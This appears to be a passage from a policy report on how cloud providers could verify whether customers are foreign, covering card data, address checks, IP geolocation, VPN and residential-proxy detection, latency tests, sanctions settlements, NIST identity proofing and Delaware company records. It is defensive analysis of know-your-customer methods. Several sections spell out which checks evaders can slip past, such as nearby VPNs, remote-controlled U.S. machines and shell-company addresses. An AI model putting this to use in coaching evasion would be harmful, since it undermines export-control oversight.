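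### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank normally knows who a customer is before it asks about tax status. It has seen a passport or similar document, and often proof of address. The reasonableness test is useful because the bank can compare the certification with these reliable records. A cloud provider may have only an email address, a payment method and whatever the customer has typed. If a customer invents a name, a Denver address and U.S. citizenship, comparing those answers won't expose the lie, because they are consistent with one another.

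The indicia are also less useful for detecting foreigners who claim to be American, which is what a cloud provider needs to do. FATCA is concerned with Americans who claim to be foreign, and a U.S. birthplace is very strong evidence against that claim because nearly everyone born in the United States is a citizen at birth. No foreign fact is comparably strong evidence that a customer is not American. Millions of U.S. citizens were born abroad, a customer with a German telephone number may be an American living in Berlin, and one with a Chinese passport may be a student living in Ohio. A provider that finds a foreign indicium therefore has good reason to ask the customer another question, but little reason to reject the declaration on that basis alone.

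Banks also have more time and leverage than cloud providers. An account may stay open for decades, and the bank holds the customer's money while it waits for a missing form. Someone who rents a server for a weekend attack will be gone before the provider can follow up, so the provider would have to resolve contradictions before granting access, or at least access to much computing power.

A cloud provider can partly rely on identity checks that banks have already done. When a customer pays with an ordinary bank card, the bank that issued it has usually verified somebody's identity, and the card number shows which country that bank is in.

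## Reading payment cards and billing addresses

Most cloud providers already ask new customers for a payment card. Providers hold at least billing information on their customers, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how these companies could help governments oversee AI. The study suggests that much of what providers collect could support identity verification.

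A duty that applies only to foreign customers requires a way to tell them from domestic ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether the information listed in its 2024 proposal would let providers "accurately distinguish" the two groups and, if not, what else providers should collect.

### What providers ask for today

The largest clouds ask customers for much the same information. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, asks for an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address and a telephone number, to which it sends a code. It also places a small hold on the card and tells customers that the address must match their bank's records. According to AWS, customers with a contact and billing address in India get a contract with a separate Indian company, so Amazon already sorts some customers by country using an address they typed in.

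Google Cloud also asks that the name and billing address match the card issuer's records. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, checks a telephone number and rejects internet-based ones. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* calls a later step "Identity verification by card," though a card check tests the card more than the person. After suspicious activity on a billing account, Google may request a photo ID and an image of the card or a bank statement, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*. Suspected fraud triggers this step-up check, rather than signs that the customer is foreign.

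Some smaller companies that rent out GPUs (the chips used for AI) accept payments that reveal much less. Vultr tells customers that a valid payment method "verifies your identity," but it takes cryptocurrency, PayPal and Alipay as well as cards. Customers of Vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace, can pay by card or through the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Crypto.com, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*.

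Providers designed payment card and billing address checks to make sure they get paid, so a foreign customer who pays the bill passes easily. AWS, for example, says it needs a credit card to secure the account and prevent fraud.

### What a card reveals

The first six or eight digits of a card number are the bank identification number (BIN), which identifies the issuer. A few more digits narrow this to an "account range," a block of numbers with shared characteristics. Mastercard's *API Data Elements* describes what the network records about each range, including the issuer's name, the country the range is licensed for, whether the cards are credit, debit or prepaid, and whether they are for consumers or companies. Visa keeps similar records and recommends looking up the range rather than the BIN alone, because a single BIN can contain many ranges.

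A cloud provider may see only part of this. Stripe's *The Card object* shows that a provider using Stripe to process payments receives the card's country and funding type. It also gets a "fingerprint" that reveals when two accounts use the same card number. Visa sells its data in tiers, with the issuer's country in the middle tier and the issuer's name in the top one. To get access, a merchant needs a sponsor, such as the bank that handles its card payments. Visa lists legal compliance among the permitted uses, so a provider with a duty that applies only to foreign customers could probably qualify.

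The address verification service (AVS) compares the billing address the customer enters with the one the card issuer has on file. The provider's payment company sends the address to the card network, which passes it to the issuer. According to the *Chargebacks & Disputes FAQ* from Verifi, a payments company owned by Visa, the issuer typically compares only the house number and postal code. The issuer then returns a code showing whether both match, one matches or neither does. A failed check does not automatically block the payment, according to the payment processor Global Payments, so each provider has to decide what to do with the result.

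Because the check ignores street names, it cannot distinguish 10 Astor Place from 10 Irving Place, which share a New York postal code. It also covers only addresses in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. For other cards, the provider may get a code meaning that the issuing bank is foreign and doesn't support the check. The North Carolina Office of the State Controller includes this code in a list for state agencies.

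Requiring a match would therefore reject most foreign cards. Riskified's *Reducing credit card declines from AVS mismatch* describes an online fashion shop whose address filters blocked orders from Australia and New Zealand. A cloud provider with the same filter would refuse customers whom a foreign-only duty merely requires it to verify.

Finally, the issuer authorizes the card by confirming that it is valid and that the money or credit is available. Microsoft says it may repeat this step when a customer's spending reaches a set level, and that it asks for another payment method if the issuer refuses. A second authorization shows that the card still works but doesn't show whether the same person is using it.

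Suppose all three steps point to the United States. The provider then knows that a U.S. bank issued a working card and has an address on file similar to the one the customer gave. It does not know the customer's citizenship, because U.S. banks serve foreigners too, or who owns the company. It also has no proof that the customer is in the country, because a card number works online from anywhere. If a Texan lent the card to someone abroad, the results would be the same as if the Texan were using it.

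The card is still useful, since most people bank where they live. It is hard to say how useful, because there seem to be no published figures on how many cloud customers with a U.S. card and a matching address are foreign.

### What the mismatch figures measure

The published figures on address checks are about fraud, mostly in online shopping. Riskified, which sells fraud screening to retailers, reports that among cards that support the check, 80 percent of the orders it declined had a full or partial address match. It also considers it safe to approve more than 70 percent of mobile orders with no match and more than 94 percent of those with a partial match. Its examples of honest mismatches include a student who gives a dormitory address while the bank still has the parents' address.

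Riskified has a commercial interest in showing that simple address filters work badly, and it judged the orders it declined to be risky, which doesn't prove they were fraudulent. The 80 percent figure is also hard to interpret without the match rate among good orders. If 95 percent of good orders have at least a partial match, a complete mismatch is four times as common among declined orders (20 percent against 5). If only 80 percent of good orders do, a complete mismatch is equally common in both groups and doesn't help the retailer distinguish them.

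Address checks help detect card fraud, but a cloud provider needs to know whether a customer is foreign. A foreign customer using her own U.S. card is not committing fraud, and her address may match the one on file. An American student who has just moved may fail the check. A mismatch is a reason to ask where the customer lives, but it's poor evidence that the customer lives abroad.

### Prepaid and virtual cards

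Some prepaid cards are sold with little or no identity check, so the issuing country may show only where somebody bought the card. Providers can usually detect prepaid cards. Stripe labels them, and Mastercard has a separate flag for anonymous prepaid programs, which a provider could use to identify the cards with the weakest checks. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot a declined card* rules out prepaid and virtual cards for Azure, while Google Cloud warns that it may not accept them.

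Virtual cards, which exist only as a number, are harder to detect. Neither Stripe's card record nor Visa's list of attributes has a field for them. A provider could buy data on them or keep its own list, but labeling a whole range of card numbers as virtual could mislabel physical cards in that range. Virtual cards aren't necessarily anonymous, since many banks issue them to existing customers to protect against theft.

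Azure's rule against virtual and prepaid cards can block honest customers. In *Revolut Debit Cards not Accepted?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, M (2026) asked why Azure rejected a Visa debit card from Revolut, a British financial technology firm, when Amazon's and Google's clouds accepted it. A Microsoft moderator suggested that the rule was the cause, because Revolut's cards are often classified as virtual or prepaid.

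That is one customer, and providers don't seem to publish how many others they turn away this way. Some Americans have few alternatives to prepaid cards. About 4 percent of U.S. households had no bank account in 2023, according to a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation survey, though probably few of them rent servers. Under a duty that applies only to foreign customers, a provider could accept the card and ask for other evidence of the customer's status.

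### U.S. accounts with owners abroad

A founder in Singapore can set up a Delaware company without visiting the United States and then open a U.S. business account through a financial technology firm such as Mercury. These firms often work through a U.S. partner bank, so the company gets a card issued in the United States. This is legitimate, but it makes a foreign-owned company look American.

The card data may show that another firm is involved. Mastercard's record has an "affiliate" field for cases where one issuer uses a range belonging to a sponsor, and Visa marks BINs that several issuers share. Neither field shows where the account holder lives. Small American banks also share number ranges, and Mastercard's example of an affiliate is a community bank in California. Treating every shared range as suspicious would therefore flag many ordinary U.S. customers. There seem to be no public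 figures on how many of these accounts belong to people abroad.

Asking about ownership works better here. The founder has probably already shown a passport to the firm that opened the account and has no obvious reason to hide from a cloud provider.

### Corporate cards and invoices

A corporate card is easy to recognize, because Mastercard and Visa both mark cards as consumer or commercial. But the mark doesn't show which company in a group is the customer. The French subsidiary of a New York company may pay with its parent's American card, and an employee in Toronto may carry a card from a company in Ohio.

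Almost every business customer could have a corporate card, so a provider that treated all such cards as doubtful would be checking most of its business customers. It makes more sense to use the card type to decide which questions to ask. For example, if a customer opens an account as an individual but pays with a corporate card, the account may belong to a company with owners to disclose.

Large customers often pay invoices by bank transfer. The transfer normally shows the payer's name and bank, and the provider can compare that name with the one on the contract.

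A transfer under a name other than the customer's is easy to notice but often innocent. Parent companies pay for subsidiaries, universities pay for researchers, and agencies pay for clients. It is more worrying if an unrelated company in Hong Kong pays the bills of a small firm in Texas, because the payer may be the real user. There seems to be no published figure for how often third parties pay cloud invoices, so a provider would have to work out from its own accounts how many customers a check for this would affect.

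### Cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency wallet address does not include a country. It could help an investigator trace the payment later, but it is almost no use to the provider at sign-up. Many providers use a payment company such as BitPay, which may know more about the payer than it shares with them.

The provider always knows when a customer has paid in cryptocurrency, but the payment doesn't indicate whether the customer is foreign. Plenty of Americans own cryptocurrency, and some prefer it for privacy. Vultr and Vast.ai do not appear to publish how many of their customers pay with it or where those customers live. The provider can ask for another signal, and a customer could resolve much of the doubt by putting a U.S. bank card on file.

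### Forwarding addresses and registered agents

Many businesses in the United States receive mail for customers and forward it, including to other countries. The address such a business provides is real, and if the customer's bank has it on file, the address check returns a perfect match.

The U.S. Postal Service requires these businesses to register and marks their locations in its address data, so a provider with good address-checking software can usually identify them. Smaller or informal arrangements, such as using a cousin's address, look like any other home address. Flagged customers would include home-based business owners who don't want to publish their address, full-time travelers, and Americans living abroad. There seem to be no figures on what share of flagged cloud customers is foreign.

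Registered agents cause a similar problem for companies. Every Delaware corporation must have an agent in the state to receive legal papers, and the agent's address may be a foreign-owned company's only U.S. address. It is also the legal address of many American companies. One building in Wilmington, 1209 North Orange Street, has served as the registered address of more than 250,000 companies, including some of the largest in the country.

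A provider can keep a list of such addresses, but rejecting them would be unreasonable. The provider should instead ask where the company actually operates. The proposal would require foreign businesses to give their "principal place of business," and a provider could ask the same of every company.

### U.S. persons with foreign cards

The same signals also make some U.S. persons look foreign. Estimates of how many American civilians live abroad range from about 4 million to 9 million, and many of them, like the U.S. citizen in Berlin, use local banks.

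People who have recently moved to the United States can be in the same position. More than a million international students attend American universities, and some, like the Chinese student in Ohio, may keep using a foreign card or Alipay for months. Their banks probably don't support the address check, so it can't show that they have moved. No published figures show how many students or Americans abroad rent servers with foreign cards.

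Military addresses are an exception because Army Post Office boxes serve American troops and officials overseas but have U.S. postal codes. A provider that relied on such an address would wrongly place the customer in the United States, but would usually be right to treat the customer as a U.S. person.

A customer whom the provider wrongly treats as foreign can correct the error, though some will find it harder than others. The American in Berlin can show a U.S. passport, but the student in Ohio has to prove that they are physically in the United States, and a payment card can't be used to prove that.

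## Locating the customer by IP address

An IP address might show that the student in Ohio is really in Ohio, which a payment card can't do. The provider sees the address whenever a customer opens the sign-up page or logs in, and can use a database to match it to a country almost instantly. This requires nothing from the customer, and it is the only routine signal of where someone is now, rather than where they bank or receive mail.

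### How an address becomes a country

Five regional registries give out blocks of IP addresses and keep public records of who holds each block. The holder's country is a good guide to where customers are when the holder is a small internet company that serves one country, but not when the holder uses its addresses elsewhere or leases them out. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) describes a list from Larus, a leasing company, that places 6,747 blocks in 114 countries. Nearly all the blocks come from the African registry, although Africa has only 54 countries.

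The Larus list is a geofeed, a file in which a network operator lists the locations of its own addresses. The operator normally links to the file from its registry record, and anyone can download it. Gasser and Beverly found more than 5,000 geofeeds in November 2026, covering nearly 335 million addresses of the older IPv4 type. According to *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication* (2025), geofeeds help when an internet company renumbers its network and other sources go out of date.

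Many geofeeds are badly maintained. Each week, between 12 and 20 percent of the links failed, and about one in five files broke the format rules. Contradictions about the country were much rarer. Of the about 281,000 blocks that appeared in more than one geofeed, roughly 1,200, or 0.4 percent, were listed under different countries.

Operators declare the locations in a geofeed themselves, and an outsider can't easily confirm them. Operators can sign the files cryptographically, which shows that the files come from the holder of the addresses but not that the locations are correct. Gasser and Beverly found no signed files.

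Delay measurements are an independent check. A computer at a known place sends a message to the address and times the reply. Because signals have a maximum speed, a quick reply means the machine is nearby.

Companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo use sources like these to build commercial databases. A database lists one location for each range of addresses, so everyone in the range is assigned the same location.

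### How often the country is right

IP geolocation databases nearly always get the country right for ordinary connections. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, and each put fewer than 1 percent of the observations in the wrong country. About 16,000 observations came from measurement devices whose hosts report their location, and the rest came from internet speed tests at schools with known coordinates.

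Locations within a country were less accurate, especially for mobile networks, which can share addresses among customers spread over a wide area. The median error was 179 to 207 km for mobile connections and 3 to 16 km for fixed ones.

The researchers removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, partly to exclude VPNs, so the result applies to people who aren't disguising their location. The remaining errors were concentrated in a few groups. Two databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. One percent of the sample is 373 observations, so these connections accounted for more than 40 percent of each database's wrong-country errors. A provider using either database would have mistaken these foreign users for people in the United States, which is the more serious error under a duty that applies only to foreign customers.

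Databases do worse on machines that scan the internet, many of which are rented servers. Ye, Ryan and colleagues timed replies from 113,655 scanning addresses and compared the results with two databases (*Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, 2026). MaxMind's free database gave a physically impossible location for 5.4 percent of the addresses, and IPinfo's did so for 1.1 percent, meaning that the reply arrived sooner than a signal could have traveled from that location. An impossible location may still be in the right country. But the method misses smaller errors that are consistent with the reply time, so the databases probably gave more wrong locations than these figures suggest. These errors matter to cloud providers because customers often manage their accounts from other servers.

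Some published error rates are much higher but come from unusual samples. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) reports country-level disagreements for about 30 percent of the addresses it corrected. Those addresses had already shown inconsistencies, so the figure isn't a general error rate.

### What a location can establish

Even a correct lookup shows only the location of a connection, not the nationality of the person using it. The 2024 proposal lists four ways to be a U.S. person, and a lookup bears directly on only one of them, presence in the United States. An IP address is weak evidence of citizenship or permanent residence, and no evidence of which country's laws a company was formed under.

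A reliable U.S. location would therefore show that an individual is not foreign, though a German location would not prove that they are. But foreign customers have reason to fake a U.S. location, and they can do so with a VPN subscription that costs only a few dollars a month.

When the customer is a company, an IP address shows at most where one employee or automated program is working. The owner in Singapore may never log in to the Delaware company's account. Location is also only a hint under the headquarters test of the November 2026 rule. If every administrator of a supposedly Singaporean customer logs in from Hangzhou, the data center has a reason to ask where the company is run.

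### What VPNs, proxies and remote machines change

A VPN sends the user's traffic through a server that passes it on under the server's own address. Someone in Shanghai who selects a VPN server in Chicago therefore reaches the cloud provider from a Chicago address. The database correctly places that address in Chicago, even though the user is in Shanghai. VPN servers are often in data centers, so the address may look unusual for a home user.

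A residential proxy removes that clue by using a household's connection. In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) traced how this works in a large commercial network. The user's traffic goes to the proxy company's gateway, then to a device in somebody's home, and then to the website. The device forwards encrypted traffic that it can't read. Proxy companies pay some households to take part, while others have installed an app without realizing what it does.

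Remote control is different because the session runs on a machine in the United States. A person abroad might control a computer in Texas and open the cloud account in that computer's browser, so the provider sees a real U.S. computer and its U.S. connection. The machine might be a home PC, a server from another cloud company, or part of a "laptop farm," where someone in the United States hosts computers for people working from abroad.

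### The delay test

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. A message has to go out and come back, so the round-trip time limits how far away the replying machine can be:

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a cloud provider's server is in Virginia and the customer is 12,500 km away, roughly the distance to Taiwan. The customer connects through a VPN server near Virginia. The provider sends a short test message, or ping, to the address it can see. The VPN server replies in 5 milliseconds, so it must be within about 500 km.

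The provider then uses its web page to make the customer's browser return a message. This message has to travel to the customer and back, so the reply takes at least about 125 milliseconds (12,500 ÷ 100). The gap of at least 120 milliseconds suggests that the browser isn't where the address is.

In *CalcuLatency*, Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024) built a system that compares how long the browser and the VPN server take to reply. Each message to the browser includes a random value that the browser must return, so it can't reply early. In the paper's example, a user in India connects through Canada to a server in the United States. The browser replies in 250 milliseconds and the VPN server in 35 milliseconds, a difference of 215 milliseconds.

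The system treated any latency gap above 50 milliseconds as a sign of a distant VPN or proxy. It wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections. It flagged 89.1 percent of VPN connections in controlled tests but only 63.9 percent in tests with volunteers. In about two-thirds of the VPN connections it missed, the server was within 650 miles of the user.

A 50-millisecond threshold can miss foreign users close to the United States, because a signal could travel 5,000 km and back in that time. A user in Bogotá with a VPN server in Miami, about 2,400 km away, might add as little as 24 milliseconds of delay. A user in London with a server in New York, about 5,600 km away, would add at least 56 milliseconds. The test is better at detecting users in Asia than in Canada or Latin America.

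A long delay doesn't prove that the user is far away, because congestion and satellite links slow down honest customers too. A short delay is stronger evidence, since no relay can make a signal travel faster. If the browser replies to a server in Columbus in 10 milliseconds or less, it must be running within about 1,000 km of it. That rules out a browser in Shanghai, but the area includes Toronto, so the result doesn't establish which country the browser is in.

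Many VPN servers ignore pings, which leaves the provider without the shorter of the two times. In *SNITCH*, Schwartz, Manor and Otung (2025) estimated that time by pinging other machines near the address's listed location. Their method was up to 93 percent accurate, depending on the region. It needs a reasonably accurate location database, because a wrong listing would lead it to ping machines in the wrong place.

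Proxy operators can also interfere with the comparison. Ali and colleagues found that operators could cut the share of proxy connections that timing methods detect from 99 percent to 8 percent by changing how they schedule traffic. Their own method, which looks at broader traffic patterns, let a website detect 98 percent of proxy connections while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 percent of direct ones. They tested it on one proxy network, using simulated browsing for the comparison, so it might do worse with real customers.

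The delay test fails when a foreign customer remotely controls a machine inside the country. If somebody in Taiwan controls a computer in Virginia, the ping and the browser message both reach that computer, and both replies may arrive in 5 milliseconds. The long delay is on the separate connection between the person and the computer, and the cloud provider can't see that connection.

### Lists of known VPNs and proxies

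A simpler method is to buy a list of addresses that VPNs and proxies are known to use. Schwartz and colleagues cite accuracy figures of 95 to 99 percent, but these come from companies that sell detection services. The lists work well for established VPN services but miss new private servers until someone adds them, so they are less likely to catch someone who has set up a private server to avoid detection than an ordinary subscriber to a popular VPN.

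Residential proxies are harder to list because there are so many of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes a network that authorities took down in May 2024. According to the indictment, YunHe Wang and others infected home computers with malware from 2014 to July 2022 and sold access to the computers' internet connections. The computers had used more than 19 million IP addresses, including 613,841 in the United States. Far fewer were available on any one day, since those totals cover eight years, but a foreign customer needs only one U.S. address to appear to be in the United States.

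Wang allegedly earned about $99 million from the sales. He ran the network from about 150 servers and leased roughly 76 of them from U.S. providers. Wang, a citizen of China and of St. Kitts and Nevis, was thus the kind of cloud customer the 2024 proposal is meant to identify.

Authorities and technology companies have since acted against several more networks. Google took legal action in 2025 against BadBox 2.0, a network of infected devices, and later linked it to the proxy company IPIDEA, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026). In January 2026 Google disrupted IPIDEA, which had advertised 6.1 million IP addresses, updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that more than 550 threat groups, some of them from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used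 IPIDEA's addresses in a single week.

Some of IPIDEA's customers moved to NetNut, which belongs to Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed Israeli company. On July 2, 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of internet domains connected with NetNut, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Alarum had earlier disputed the description of NetNut as a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Google estimated that the network had at least 2 million devices.

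Another takedown followed on November 2. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes Android TV boxes that came with software for renting out their owners' connections. Experts involved in the operation expected it to cut off the network's access to more than 10 million other devices.

These operations reduce the supply of addresses, but perhaps not for long. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that operators who lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors. An address can then move from one brand to another, so a cloud provider has to keep its list up to date.

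### Honest customers who look foreign or hidden

Many honest customers connect from unexpected places. An American on vacation in Spain may log in through a hotel's Wi-Fi. A roaming phone often sends its traffic through its home carrier, so the same American could appear to be in the United States when using the phone, and a French visitor to Ohio could appear to be in France.

An employer's network can also make a customer appear to be in the wrong country. If a German company sends all staff traffic through Frankfurt, its employee in Ohio will seem to be in Germany. An employee in Paris whose company uses a gateway in New Jersey will seem to be in the United States.

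Other people use VPNs for privacy or to protect themselves on public Wi-Fi. Some privacy tools hide the user's exact address without changing the country. Apple's iCloud Private Relay normally works this way, so a provider that treated it like any other VPN would discard a fairly useful location. Google's researchers also warn that people with hijacked devices may find their own legitimate traffic flagged, so an American family with a hijacked TV box could look suspicious to a cloud provider.

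Even perfect VPN detection would produce many false alarms, because customers who are truthful about their location also use VPNs. Suppose 100,000 customers claim to be in the United States, but 1,000 of them are abroad and using a VPN. If 10 percent of the 99,000 who really are in the United States also use one, a perfect detector would flag 10,900 customers, of whom only about 9 percent are abroad.

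The provider can ask flagged customers to turn off their VPN and reconnect. Many could do so in a minute, though an employee may not be allowed to bypass a company's network.

### What sanctions cases show about unused IP data

The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, has penalized companies that had evidence of a customer's location and didn't act on it.

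BitGo, a California company that provides digital wallets, agreed to pay $98,830 in a settlement that OFAC announced on December 30, 2020. According to OFAC's notice, BitGo processed 183 transactions for people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. It recorded their IP addresses at login for security but did not use them for sanctions compliance. From April 2018 it asked new customers which country they were in and generally accepted their answers.

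Swedbank Latvia also relied on what a customer told it. The customer had used its online banking from an IP address in Crimea. When a U.S. bank raised concerns about the payments, the customer denied any connection with Crimea, and Swedbank Latvia accepted the denial despite its own records. On June 20, 2023, OFAC announced that Swedbank Latvia had agreed to pay $3,430,900 because of 386 transactions.

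The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken checked customers' locations when they opened accounts but didn't block later transactions from IP addresses in sanctioned countries. Some customers later traded from what appeared to be Iran. On November 28, 2022, OFAC announced a $362,158.70 settlement covering 826 transactions.

OFAC evidently expects a company to use IP data it already has, even if another department collected it for a different purpose, and to keep checking after sign-up. Its *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* (2021) also recommends looking for known VPN addresses and improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan.

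Sanctions law is stricter than a duty covering only foreign customers would be. A company can be liable for a sanctions violation it didn't know about, and an Iranian address may be a reason to block a transaction. Under the 2024 proposal, a German address would only be a reason to check whether the customer was a U.S. person. In all three settlements, the companies already had addresses that pointed to the sanctioned places, so they didn't have to detect a well-hidden connection.

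The expectation that companies will follow up on contradictions carries over more easily. The proposal, as AGORA reproduces it, would require providers to record how they resolved any "substantive discrepancy" in a foreign customer's identifying information. If a customer claimed to live in Ohio but logged in from Shanghai for a year, a provider that never asked why would struggle to show it had used reasonable due diligence.

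## Checking identity documents and company records

Examining an identity document is the strongest check a cloud provider can ordinarily make on a person. A U.S. passport, for example, shows that its holder is a U.S. citizen, which the provider can't learn from a payment card or an IP address. For a company, the closest equivalent is searching official registers, but in the United States these rarely record who owns the company.

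### Documents or other methods

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider could verify foreign customers through documents, "non-documentary" methods, or both. Documentary verification means examining a passport or similar document. Non-documentary verification means comparing the customer's details with independent records, such as those of a credit bureau or telephone company. The text AGORA reproduces doesn't list acceptable documents or methods, so each provider would choose its own and write them down.

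The preamble to the draft, in the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), explains that the department decided against requiring national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. A provider would need a plan for customers who can't produce the requested documents, and a way for legitimate customers who fail the check to resolve the problem. If it couldn't verify a company by either method, it would have to gather more information about the individuals behind the company, including those who sign for the account.

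Non-documentary methods work better for Americans than for foreigners. Someone who has lived in Denver for twenty years probably has a long U.S. credit history, but a new customer in Jakarta probably has none. A duty to verify only foreign customers therefore applies to the people U.S. databases cover least, so a provider would have to rely mainly on their documents.

### How a remote check works

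The department also asked whether the rule should refer to the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government agency. The current version is revision 4 of Special Publication 800-63. Its volume on checking identities, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), describes how to establish that a claimed identity exists and that it belongs to the applicant. An online check typically has five steps:

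1. **Capture.** The customer photographs the document with a phone or webcam during the session. The software looks for signs that the physical document is present and that the camera isn't pointing at a picture of it.
2. **Authenticity tests.** The software examines the layout and security features, looks for alterations, and compares the printed text with the machine-readable lines or barcode. If a passport has a chip, a phone can read it and check the issuing government's digital signature.
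3. **Face match.** The software compares a new photograph of the customer with the portrait on the document.
4. **Liveness test.** The software tries to establish that a live person is in front of the camera, and not a mask, a printed photograph or a recording.
5. **Database comparison.** The provider compares the name, date of birth and document number with the issuer's records or another reliable source.

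NIST sets maximum error rates for identity checks. A system that inspects images of documents may accept at most 10 percent of fraudulent ones and reject at most 10 percent of genuine ones. Automated face matching may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. A liveness test must let through fewer than 7 percent of impersonation attempts.

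If a system only just met these limits and its errors were independent, the share of honest customers who passed both the document test and the face match would be:

0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891

About 11 in 100 would fail, before counting any mistakes in the liveness test. The face match and liveness test don't stop a forger who puts his own photograph on a fake license, because he is a live person whose face matches the portrait. The document test might miss one such forgery in ten, leaving the database comparison to catch it. That comparison should expose an invented name, but it may miss a forgery that carries a real person's details, unless the face match can use the issuer's own photograph.

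NIST combines these checks into three identity assurance levels (IALs). IAL1 requires one piece of evidence and makes the face match optional. IAL2 normally requires two pieces, at least one of them "strong." Strong evidence must, among other things, carry a portrait or other biometric and come from an issuer under regular public oversight. A single "superior" document, which has a digital signature the provider can check, can replace the two pieces. IAL3 requires the customer to appear in person or at a supervised kiosk.

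IAL2 is the highest level a cloud provider could realistically apply to customers around the world. A higher level would require them to visit a kiosk, and a student in Jakarta won't do that to rent one server. The proposal doesn't specify a level.

Even IAL3 wouldn't establish whether a customer is foreign, because NIST's core information doesn't include citizenship. It consists of a name, a date of birth, an address and a government identifier such as a license number.

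### What each document proves

The table assumes that each document is genuine and belongs to the person who presents it.

| Document | What it shows about U.S.-person status | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. passport | Citizenship, with a rare exception for non-citizen nationals, mostly from American Samoa | Almost nothing |
| U.S. birth certificate | Citizenship in nearly every case | Whether it belongs to the applicant, since it has no photograph |
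| Green card | Permanent residence | Whether the holder still has that status |
| Enhanced driver's license, from one of five states on the Canadian border | Citizenship, because these states issue it only to citizens | Very little |
| Ordinary driver's license | That a state issued it, normally to a resident | Citizenship, immigration status and current location |
| Foreign passport | Citizenship of another country | Whether the holder is also a U.S. citizen, has a green card or is in the United States |
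| U.S. visa or entry stamp | Permission to travel to the country, or a past arrival | Whether the holder is there now |

A driver's license, the document most Americans would show first, is limited evidence that a customer is not foreign. States issue ordinary licenses to foreign students and workers, and some issue them without regard to immigration status. Even a license that meets the federal REAL ID standard shows only that the holder had lawful status when the state issued it.

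The Treasury Department has used a looser standard when deciding whose records to delete from a federal database of company owners. According to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026), a link to a U.S. passport or driver's license can be enough to believe that someone is a U.S. person. That rule is meant to reduce paperwork. A cloud provider that used the same standard would let any foreigner with an old U.S. driver's license skip verification.

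No document shows that its holder is in the United States today. That is a problem for the Chinese student in Ohio, who is a U.S. person only because of where they are. A passport, student visa and Ohio license would show that the student had been allowed to enter the country and had probably lived in Ohio.

A code sent by mail comes closer to showing where the student is. NIST accepts one at IAL2 if the provider takes the postal address from the document and confirms it with an authoritative source. If the student types in a code that arrived in Columbus on Tuesday, someone was collecting the mail there that week. NIST warns that relatives can intercept such codes and fraudsters can have mail forwarded. The code is better evidence when the student's connection also passes the delay test from a nearby server.

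### What company registers leave out

American companies are created under state law, and each state keeps its own register. Delaware's free online search gives a company's name, file number, date of formation and registered agent. This confirms that the company exists under U.S. law, but it doesn't show whether the beneficial owners are U.S. persons.

The register was designed so that courts and creditors could confirm that a company exists and find out where to deliver legal papers. Owners can transfer shares without filing anything, and Delaware doesn't require founders to name the owners when they form a company. Corporations file an annual report that names their directors and an officer, which might help with the Delaware company run from Toronto if its non-citizen chief executive is listed. Limited liability companies, a popular form for small businesses, don't file an annual report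 in Delaware.

Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act. From January 1, 2024, it required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). The Act defines a beneficial owner much as the cloud proposal does.

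FinCEN exempted domestic companies from beneficial ownership reporting through an interim rule in March 2025. It made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a U.S. state or tribal jurisdiction still have to report, and only about foreign individuals. FinCEN is also deleting what U.S. persons already reported. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that this is "not necessarily" the end of reporting for domestic companies. The Act remains law, so a later administration could try to bring reporting back.

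Cloud providers never had access to the database, which the law reserved for government agencies and for banks checking their customers, so the exemption didn't deprive them of records they could search. But the reporting duty made companies work out who their beneficial owners were, and a provider could have asked for the same list. A small company can now truthfully reply that it doesn't have to file such a list with any federal register.

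### Tracing the Delaware company's owner in Singapore

Suppose the provider wants to confirm who owns the Delaware company whose sole owner lives in Singapore. The state register shows that the company exists and gives the address of its agent in Wilmington. If the company is a corporation, its annual report may name the owner, perhaps with a Singapore address, because a sole owner is often also a director. Delaware limited liability companies don't file annual reports.

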